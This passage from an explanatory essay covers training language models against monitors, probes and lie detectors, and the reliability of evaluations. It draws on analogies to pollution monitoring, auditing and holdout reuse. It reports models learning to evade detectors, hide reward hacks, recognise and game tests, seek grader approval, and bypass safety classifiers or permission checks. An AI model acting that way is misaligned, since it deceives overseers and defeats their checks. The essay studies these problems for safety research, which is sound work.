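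|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did this despite being a poor detector. In tests, it caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of harmless responses. Penalizing that many harmless responses would have overwhelmed the reward for correct answers, whereas screening them out only wastes data.

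The biography probe failed for a different reason. It caught 68% of the hacks in data collected beforehand, but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking increased rapidly. The improved judge eliminated the hacking, but the biographies remained unreliable. A fact-checker found support for 32% of their claims, compared with 11% with no monitor and 49% with no loophole.

The experiments cover one small model and three loopholes that the researchers planted and could label reliably. A larger model may find subtler ways past a monitor, and a developer who doesn't know the loophole can't easily tell whether lowering the threshold catches more hacks or only flags more honest work. Wong and colleagues say that better monitoring can't replace careful design of the training environment.

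### Training with a lie detector

An earlier study, Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), found that the same kind of training can lead to opposite results. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a finance chief asks a company's app about rumours of a problem, and the background notes say that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

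The lie detector was a probe trained on 5% of the examples. The set-up imitated human raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless someone points out the lie. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. The researchers used these values to label the training data and then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it.

If every lie were equally likely to be caught, the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 3 × the catch rate, and honesty would be the better strategy once the detector caught more than a third of lies. But in the experiments, models trained with RL lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the original data. They had learned to tell the lies it missed. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of the lies in that data lied 93% of the time, and another trained with a detector that caught 95% lied 8%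 of the time.

The outcome also depended on the training method. In RL, the model writes several answers to each question and learns which scored best, so it can search for lies that get past the detector. Cundy and Gleave compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of answers and doesn't score the model's own attempts. With DPO and a realistic detector, models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers.

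A third factor was the KL penalty, which developers commonly add to keep a model's outputs close to those of an earlier version. Because the earlier version was mostly honest here, a stronger penalty brought lying down towards zero when the detector caught about 70% of lies. The penalty's strength made much less difference when the detector caught about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this protection is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

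The Obfuscation Atlas, a 2026 study by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, tested many combinations of these settings with probes in a coding environment. As Zhou and Tao summarise it, a weak KL penalty commonly led to reward hacking and to models that evaded the probe, while honesty appeared when the KL penalty and the detection penalty were both high enough. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty in the reward was enough to cause drift, contrary to their reading of the Atlas.

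### Probes on a frozen copy

A developer can keep drift in a model's activations during training from affecting a probe's score by running the probe on an unchanged copy of the original model. The model in training writes a response, the copy reads it, and the probe examines the copy's activations. Because training can't alter the copy, the score can fall only if the text changes.

A model can still learn to evade a probe that reads a frozen copy's activations. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and their models found wording that it scored as honest. Another drawback is that a frozen copy shows how the original model represents a text, not what the trained model was computing when it wrote that text. Wong and colleagues read the trained model's own activations, which they consider the most realistic setup for large-scale training.

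In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to train the model to make fewer false claims. The team is at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose investment in this kind of training had drawn some of the criticism Nanda was answering. One set of probes finds doubtful claims in a response, and the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes, which read the frozen copy, reward the model for good retractions and corrections.

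The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made it more careful afterwards, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the probes continuing to run after training.

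Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had learned to game the reward. It made as many factual claims per response as before, about 63, so it had not become vaguer. The reward probes also worked equally well on the trained model's activations and on the frozen copy's, which suggests little drift. The probes cost about $3,800 for 300 steps of training, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large language model with web search.

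This supports Nanda's argument about the easiest route, since learning good corrections was apparently easier for the model than misleading the probe. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training could change that. The same language model labelled the probes' training data and measured the results, so an error shared by both stages could have gone unnoticed, although the team checked samples by hand.

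### Why the monitor's own reading is not enough

A developer who trains with any of these monitors has to find out whether it worked, and neither a good test result beforehand nor a low monitor reading afterwards is enough to show that. In Zhou and Tao's coding experiments, all three monitors used in training had passed the same test, yet near-zero readings accompanied hacking in 9% to 97% of outputs.

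The test before training measured how well a monitor could sort an earlier model's outputs, but training then produced different outputs. A monitor's average reading could even be lower in runs with more hacking. One monitor averaged 0.02 in the run that ended with 93% hacks, and 0.13 and 0.15 in the runs that ended with 13% and 9%.

Part of the explanation is that, under two of Zhou and Tao's penalties, a response lost reward only if it looked more suspicious than the average response to the same problem. The model could therefore reduce its penalties without becoming honest. They also used a weak KL penalty, as in the Atlas settings where hacking was common. The results show that very different outcomes can produce the same reading, but three runs per monitor are too few to show how often this happens.

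Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. In the three runs with the fewest hacks, 70% to 79% of the solutions that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the other runs. The hidden tests measure whether the code works, regardless of how innocent a response looks, and training did not use their results.

A second monitor is a weaker check, even if developers keep it out of training. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three other judges, which had no influence on the training, fell by 30% to 34%. All the judges were language models and apparently shared many weaknesses. A check on behaviour itself avoids this problem, but it can be hard to obtain outside programming. For medical chat, Wong and colleagues relied on answers that physicians had written.

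### Rewarding informative reasoning

The designs so far all let a monitor's verdicts influence training. Bakker and Anwar avoid this by rewarding a model for writing reasoning that helps to predict its own output. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning. For each output, the method compares how likely the model finds it after its own reasoning with how likely it finds it after all the sampled pieces of reasoning on average:

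**reward = log (probability given its own reasoning ÷ average probability given all the sampled reasoning)**

The method then divides this by the length of the output. Suppose there are four responses, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning in the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning is so generic that the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is log(1), which is zero. Harmless-looking filler therefore gets no reward, even though no monitor has read it.

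An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), points out a weakness in the reward. Reasoning in a private code would also count as informative, because the model could read it even if a monitor couldn't. Current models have only a limited ability to reason in such codes. As a further safeguard, Bakker and Anwar penalize the model when a given piece of reasoning starts leading to different outputs, so it loses reward if it gives old words new meanings.

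In one test, they started with a Qwen model that had learned to hide its hacks from a monitor on basic programming problems:

| Model | Hacks | Correct solutions | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After training without the safeguard | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After training with the safeguard | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

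With the safeguard, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all outputs to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model hacking less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks that remained. The reward has no explicit term for hacking or correctness, but it apparently moved the model towards reasoning that the model had always been able to turn into correct code.

The method also worked on a model that had learned to deny product defects and hide this from monitors. The model had learned this from written documents, without any penalty. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. A third test used a model whose reasoning had lost detail because its training rewarded short reasoning. On difficult science questions, the model regained 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the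 savings in length. On competition mathematics, which the new training had not covered, it regained only 24% of the lost monitorability.

Models without such damage also improved. On three sets of harmful requests, both text monitors and probes became better at predicting whether a response would be safe.

Another approach makes the monitor's success part of the model's reward. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a model received a reward of 4 when it showed a particular behaviour, such as deliberately giving a wrong answer, and a monitor correctly predicted this from its reasoning. The reward was −2 whenever the monitor was wrong, and 0 when the monitor correctly predicted that the behaviour was absent. This gives the model a reason to be readable, but on its own, the scheme rewards open misconduct more than good work. The paper acknowledges that the scheme does not guarantee that the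 model stays accurate at ordinary tasks.

Bakker and Anwar cite earlier work in which rewarding a model for a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains, possibly because a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning. Their method needs no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn around. But they repaired only models that researchers had deliberately trained to be less monitorable. They have yet to test whether the gains survive if a developer later trains the same model against a monitor.

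## Inspection timetables and recognisable tests

Most of the monitors described so far checked everything the optimizer did. Many overseers have the resources to check only some of the time, and an optimizer that knows when they will check can behave well only at those times.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long measured air pollution this way. The Clean Air Act requires counties to keep fine particles in their air below legal limits. Most monitoring sites collect the particles on filters, which staff have to replace and then analyse in a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran one day in six. It let hundreds of sites use the cheaper schedule, and it published a calendar of the monitoring days before each year began.

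### The days nobody measured

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites where a monitor ran every sixth day. A NASA satellite passed over each site at about 10:30 every morning and recorded how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

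Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring calendar is the likely cause. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce.

Zou also looked at 490 places where a site that monitored one day in six had closed. The calendar applied nationwide, so he could tell which days the closed site would have measured. After the closures, pollution rose on those days and hardly changed on the others, so the gap disappeared. Before the closures, then, someone had been holding pollution down on monitored days without making up for it later, and the official readings had understated the normal level.

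The 1.6% gap is an average, and its size varied with recent pollution. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual limit, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal highway money, so it has the most to gain from a good reading when it is close to the limit.

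Zou doubts that factories did this on their own. They usually don't have last month's readings, and one factory cutting back makes little difference in a county with many polluters. Local governments have the readings and the motive. They also issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to start one on a monitored day. The increase was about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, far too few to account for the whole gap, but it suggests that officials took the monitoring schedule into account.

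Industry probably also played a part. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily move work between days. Power plants can't easily do this because they often run around the clock. This is only a correlation, and Zou had no direct evidence that officials asked factories to cut back.

### Announced and random checks

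A party that weighs costs against benefits will comply when

**chance of inspection × penalty ≥ gain from the violation**

Suppose a firm gains 1 for each day it breaks a rule, and an inspector can visit on one day in six. The inspector can publish the day or keep it secret and choose it at random:

| Penalty | Expected penalty each day if the day is secret | Result if the day is secret | Result if the day is published |
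|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 | Complies on all six days | Complies on one day |
| 4 | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | Complies on no day | Complies on one day |

Keeping the inspection date secret works better when the penalty is at least six times the gain from breaking the rules. Below that ratio, a secret inspection is too unlikely on any given day to deter anyone, while a published one still deters violations on the day it takes place.

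Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the example of speeding to work out when schools should announce what an exam will cover. If there are many police, or fines are high relative to the benefit of speeding, police should keep their locations secret, because drivers will then obey the limit everywhere. If there are few police and fines are low, police should announce their locations so that drivers slow down at least there.

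In an exam, the untested material is like the roads without police. A pupil who skips a topic saves the effort of learning it, which is large for pupils who find learning hard. If the exam could cover anything, these pupils may decide that no single topic is worth the work, so they learn more when the teacher tells them what to study. Pupils who learn easily will study everything if they don't know what will be tested. An earlier version, Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), therefore recommends clearly defined tests for younger children and vaguer ones for advanced students.

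An inspector can also combine the two methods. With a penalty of 4, the inspector could name four of the six days and visit on one of them at random. Each named day then has a one-in-four chance of a visit, which is just enough to deter the firm, so it complies on four days instead of one or none. Police crackdowns concentrate enforcement in a similar way. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime sometimes do best with intermittent periods of intense surveillance.

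Secret timing is harder to maintain than the table suggests. If the firm knows there is exactly one visit in every six days, it can relax as soon as the inspector has left. With a penalty of 10 and a day drawn at random, that leaves it free to break the rule on an average of two and a half days out of six. The inspector can prevent this by making a new draw every morning with a one-in-six chance of a visit. Some weeks will then have several visits and others none, but the firm can't use yesterday's visit to predict whether there will be one today.

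Random timing would be awkward for the air monitors because staff have to prepare the filters and take them to a laboratory. The EPA could draw up a random calendar in advance, but Zou doubts it would stay hidden from local polluters, since local governments may be helping them. More frequent measurement looks more promising. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou still found a response around some of those sites.

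Measuring on more days does not help if the people who run a monitor can switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for suspicious gaps in their records. It found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that operators seemed to shut down strategically.

### Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

The deterrence condition assumes that an inspector who finds a violation will report it. If that happens only some of the time, the condition becomes

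**chance of inspection × chance of a truthful report × penalty ≥ gain**

With one random visit in six days and a penalty of 10, the firm complies only if the inspector reports at least 60% of the violations.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed these arrangements for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, and independent staff remeasured pollution at a sample of the plants to check the auditors' reports. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more. The other plants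 kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

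The new system's main effect was to stop plants from rewarding lenient auditors. It did not raise the legal penalties. Under the old system, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient one, so auditors had their own reason to learn what their clients wanted to read. Once the regulator assigned and paid them, a false report no longer won them business, and the repeat measurements could expose it. Duflo and colleagues made all these changes together, so their main comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

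### Tests that a model can recognise

An optimizer that can recognise an inspection as it happens doesn't need to know the timetable. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and pollute less during it. Language models may be able to do something similar without anyone programming them to.

Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations to see whether it will lie, cheat or exceed its authority. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in such a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives an example in which a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this a "classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the correct behaviour for the evaluation.

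Models don't always put such suspicions into words, so Anthropic also measured awareness using probes on the model's activations, a tool that translates activations into written descriptions, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the situation had been a test. All three methods showed high awareness in Anthropic's automated audits, in which another AI model invents the scenarios and plays them out. Awareness was lowest when the scenarios came from real coding sessions at the company. The probes scored those scenarios about the same as genuine work, but the other two methods still showed a clear difference between the two.

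The three measures agreed only weakly. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some of them may be poor measures. Anthropic doesn't know which. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The latest figures are for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An AI investigator looked through the model's internal states during each audit, and an AI judge decided whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed or by how much.

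A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model privately took a situation for a test and behaved well without mentioning it. In other cases, it apparently recognised a test of whether it would refuse a request and complied anyway. The investigators mostly examined an early version of the model, using transcripts that a monitor had already flagged, so these cases don't show how common either pattern is.

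### How behaviour changes

To measure the effect of test awareness, Anthropic weakened three activation patterns in Mythos 5 associated with being tested and repeated 200 audit scenarios, mostly ones in which models often mention testing. Weakening one of the patterns clearly made the model mention tests less often and misbehave somewhat more, mainly by accepting permissions it couldn't verify and skipping required approvals. Attempts to preserve itself or gain power remained rare.

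These results are hard to interpret because weakening unrelated patterns sometimes increased misbehaviour by a similar amount. Some of the effect may therefore come from the interference itself, regardless of which patterns were weakened. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also described the behavioural effects of evaluation awareness as modest so far.

Telling a model that it is in a test is a simpler method, and in one case it had a much larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

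Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so peralice's experiment gives some idea of the effect that cheema found missing from Anthropic's report. The experiment covers only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The same post gives a reason to distrust good scores. On a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring was accidentally flawed. peralice had the impression that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

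### What the model thinks the grader wants

A model that behaves well in tests may value honesty, or it may have learned that honesty scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell these apart. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers a different one. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

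**grader gap = share of code in the style when graders reward it − share when leadership prefers it**

If the copies used the style 80% and 30% of the time, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. To check the method, the researchers applied it to an open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

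They then tested several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as RL continued, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed small.

In another version of the experiment, the documents said that graders reward either honesty or finishing the task at any cost. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Its behaviour depended little on what it believed about the grader early in training, but depended heavily on that belief by late in training. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it works out that the test rewards honesty, and then break its promises where it expects a different reward or none. The released o3 went through further training, so the result doesn't show how that version behaves.

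Anthropic found a milder form of this in Mythos 5. During training on coding tasks, an AI grader scored some of the model's behaviour, and the model became more aware of being graded as training went on. When Anthropic suppressed that awareness, the model's behaviour changed mostly in presentation. It less often announced that it had followed instructions or drew attention to its own good conduct, and its reward fell. Awareness of grading was low in real work at the company.

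### Why random timing is not enough

A secret inspection day deters violations because the firm can't tell it from any other day. Random timing can't create that uncertainty if tests look different from real work. Deterrence then depends on how likely a test is, given what the system can see.

Suppose that one task in six is a test, chosen at random, and that a failed test costs a model ten times what it gains from misconduct, perhaps because its developer retrains it. That would be enough to deter misconduct if tests and real tasks looked alike. But suppose some feature, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat, appears in 90% of tests and 5% of real tasks:

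| What the model sees | Chance that the task is a test | Expected penalty, if the gain is 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 78% | 7.8 | Behave |
| The feature is absent | 2% | 0.2 | Misbehave |

This model misbehaves in 10% of the tests and 95% of the real tasks. Changing the timetable doesn't affect these figures as long as one task in six is a test. A penalty would have to be almost 50 times the gain from misconduct to deter it when the feature is absent. Training can produce the same pattern without the model calculating any of this, if only its behaviour in tests affects its reward, much as the therapy chatbot learned to behave well with everyone except the users who rewarded bad advice.

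The random timetable works again if the feature appears equally often in tests and real tasks. Tests built from real sessions, which Anthropic uses for some of its audits, have this advantage. For the same reason, many variants of one artificial scenario are of limited use. In 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of scenarios involving blackmail, murder and a false accusation of financial crime. The company explained, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so its behaviour might not be representative.

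Developers can also examine real use directly, as Zou did with the satellite. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in rare cases the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and even more rarely started other agents with the permission checks disabled. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This kind of monitoring doesn't require a test that looks real, but it covers only situations that have already come up and misconduct that the monitor can detect.

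The situations that worry developers most, such as a model discovering that another model is plotting against its developers, rarely or never come up in ordinary work. Anthropic found that awareness was higher in scenarios that were inherently more suspicious, which may limit how realistic such tests can become. If a model would be just as suspicious in a real emergency, the test may still predict what it would do. Anthropic can't yet check this because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.

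## Held-back tests and rationed feedback

Even a test that a model can't recognise becomes less reliable when developers act on its results. A held-out check is a test whose results are kept out of training and used only to judge the outcome. But if developers change the system after a bad score and run the test again, their decisions pass information about the test examples into the system.

A change that makes a system neither better nor worse overall will still turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong on a fixed set of examples. About half the time, the score will go up by luck. Developers who keep the changes that raise the score will gradually fit the system to those examples, which is called overfitting.

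In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used pure noise to show how far reusing held-back data can inflate a score. They generated 20,000 examples with random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They used half of the examples to find attributes that seemed to predict the label, kept those that the other half confirmed, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the second half, because they had used that half both to choose the attributes and to test the result.

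### Counting the possible systems

The amount of information that developers receive limits how misleading a test can become. Take a single system, chosen before anyone looks at the results, and measure how often it misbehaves on n test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that this measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε:

**P(difference > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)**

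Now let the developers ask k yes-or-no questions, such as whether the current version passes, and let each answer influence what they try next. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers. If each sequence leads to one final system, there are at most 2^k possible final systems. The chance that the measured rate is badly wrong for any of them is at most the sum of the separate chances:

**P(difference > ε for any of them) ≤ 2^k × 2e^(−2nε²)**

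Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

**difference ≤ √[(k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) ÷ (2n)]**

These are the results for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05:

| Feedback to the developers | Largest difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One system, tested once | 1.4 |
| 1,000 systems, all chosen before the first result | 2.3 |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | 3 |
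| 20 exact scores | 10 |
| 1,000 yes-or-no answers | 19 |

Comparing a thousand finished systems on a held-back test is fairly safe, but a thousand test results can do much more damage if each one shapes the next attempt. Exact scores make a test unreliable faster than yes-or-no answers do. A test with 10,000 examples has 10,001 possible scores, so one score can carry as much information as 13 yes-or-no answers. All these figures are worst cases.

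The bound assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the same kind of cases the system will meet later, which is the hardest condition to satisfy. If users bring new kinds of requests, or a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured rate can be wrong even if the examples have been used only once. The bound also assumes that developers learn about the examples only through the answers, so it fails if the questions leak.

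The bound also does not cover a detector's blind spots. If a detector misses some kind of misconduct, it misses it in both the test and real use, so the two rates can match exactly.

### The reusable holdout

Developers can get far more use out of the same examples if most answers reveal almost nothing. Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the developers and the held-back data, or holdout. The developers can do what they like with the training data. When they want to check a result, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program follows these steps:

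1. It calculates the figure on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training figure.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and takes one unit off a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. The developers learn only that the two figures are close, as long as their results hold up. They see a figure from the holdout, with added noise, only when they have overfitted the training data.

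Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out, however the developers choose their questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of test examples, provided few of the questions reveal overfitting. The proof uses differential privacy, which here limits how much any one test example can affect the answers.

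In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, the method still found a good classifier.

However, the theorem's formula requires about 17 million examples to guarantee answers to 1,000 questions within 10 points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence. The experiments used 10,000 examples and looser settings than the proof requires, so their success is encouraging but might not be repeated elsewhere.

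A simpler version, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and limits how many checks can fail. Suppose developers may run 1,000 checks but must stop after the fifth failure. About 8 trillion sequences of answers are then possible, a tiny fraction of the 2^1000 possible without the limit. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls from 19 points to about 4. This would suit a misconduct detector that rarely raises an alarm, but a team that keeps setting it off would soon need new test examples.

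### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem. On Kaggle, competitors submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals a new score only when it is clearly better than the old one.

The organiser chooses a step size, say 1 percentage point, and the Ladder records the lowest error rate so far. If a new submission beats that record by more than the step, the Ladder publishes its error rate, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old record. With a record of 20%, submissions with error rates of 19.6% and 35% both get the answer "20%", while one with 18.7% gets "19%".

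Competitors therefore learn when they have made a clear improvement and roughly how large it is, but nothing about small gains or how much worse a failed attempt was. This prevents them from combining many tiny lucky gains. With exact scores, competitors can do this even by guessing at random, and the resulting error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

The guarantee again comes from counting. An error rate can't fall below zero, so with a step of 5 points there can be only about 20 improvements, and all the other answers are repeats. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the published record is within about 16 points of the true one, with 95% confidence. With a million submissions, it is still within 19. Choosing the best step size for k submissions gives

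**largest error ≤ constant × (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)**

The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score every submission when there are many more than n² submissions and each can depend on earlier scores. The Ladder avoids this limit by leaving most submissions unscored.

The Ladder's guarantee is also weaker if competitors cheat with extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee that requires more examples in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank instead of each team, which removes the advantage of extra accounts.

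They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test mainly showed that the Ladder does no harm to an ordinary competition.

### How much reuse has distorted benchmarks

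In practice, reused tests have often held up much better than the worst case. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) summarises two large checks. When researchers collected new images for well-known vision benchmarks, accuracy shifted but the relative progress between models largely remained. An analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little sign of severe overfitting.

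One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect using the Ladder, even if they can see every score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points to another explanation, which is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make very similar predictions, leaving less room to exploit chance features of the test.

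The first explanation is weaker when a benchmark reports many results. Three models might have error rates of 10% and 90% on two tasks, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The second model is best if both tasks count equally, the first if only the first task counts, and the third if only the second task counts. Each model can set a record on some ranking, and each record can reveal more about the test. Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the number needed to score every submission.

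They then attacked four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. One kind of leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. The other revealed the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attack took first place on the reused examples but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% with task-by-task results. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the figures were 0.8% and 99.2%.

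These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development does similar damage. The comparison still matters for safety testing because developers usually want separate results for deception, sabotage and many other problems. Those detailed results help them fix a model, but they also use up the test faster.

Rationing feedback doesn't help with leaked questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only their initial training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. A low score on fresh questions would not show whether such a model had memorised the old ones or its developers had tuned it to them.

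If developers use a set of examples to pick the best of many versions, then report its score on those same examples, the score is probably too high. To reduce this bias, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeatedly splitting the examples, using one part to choose a version and the other to score it.

### Rejecting models with a detector

Developers can leave a misconduct detector out of training and use it as a held-out check to accept or reject finished models. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott argues that this differs from training against the detector in kind, not just in degree.

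In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The first person to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to anyone who can translate the sentence, and passers-by look up the answer. Both use the same test, but Bob's winner is no more likely than anyone else to speak French.

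The reply *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* puts the comparison in terms of odds:

**odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)**

In MacDermott's hypothetical example, 90% of aligned models pass and 10% of misaligned models do, so a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. If training against the detector removes the difference in pass rates, a pass leaves that probability at 10%.

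According to the reply, training may also change how likely a model is to be aligned before it is tested. Suppose that penalizing bad behaviour early on raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, but every model then passes. The detector is now useless, but 60% of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 50% under rejection. MacDermott rules this out in his example by assuming that every misaligned model that fails is close to one that passes. But closeness alone doesn't determine where training will go, according to the reply, because the rest of the reward matters too.

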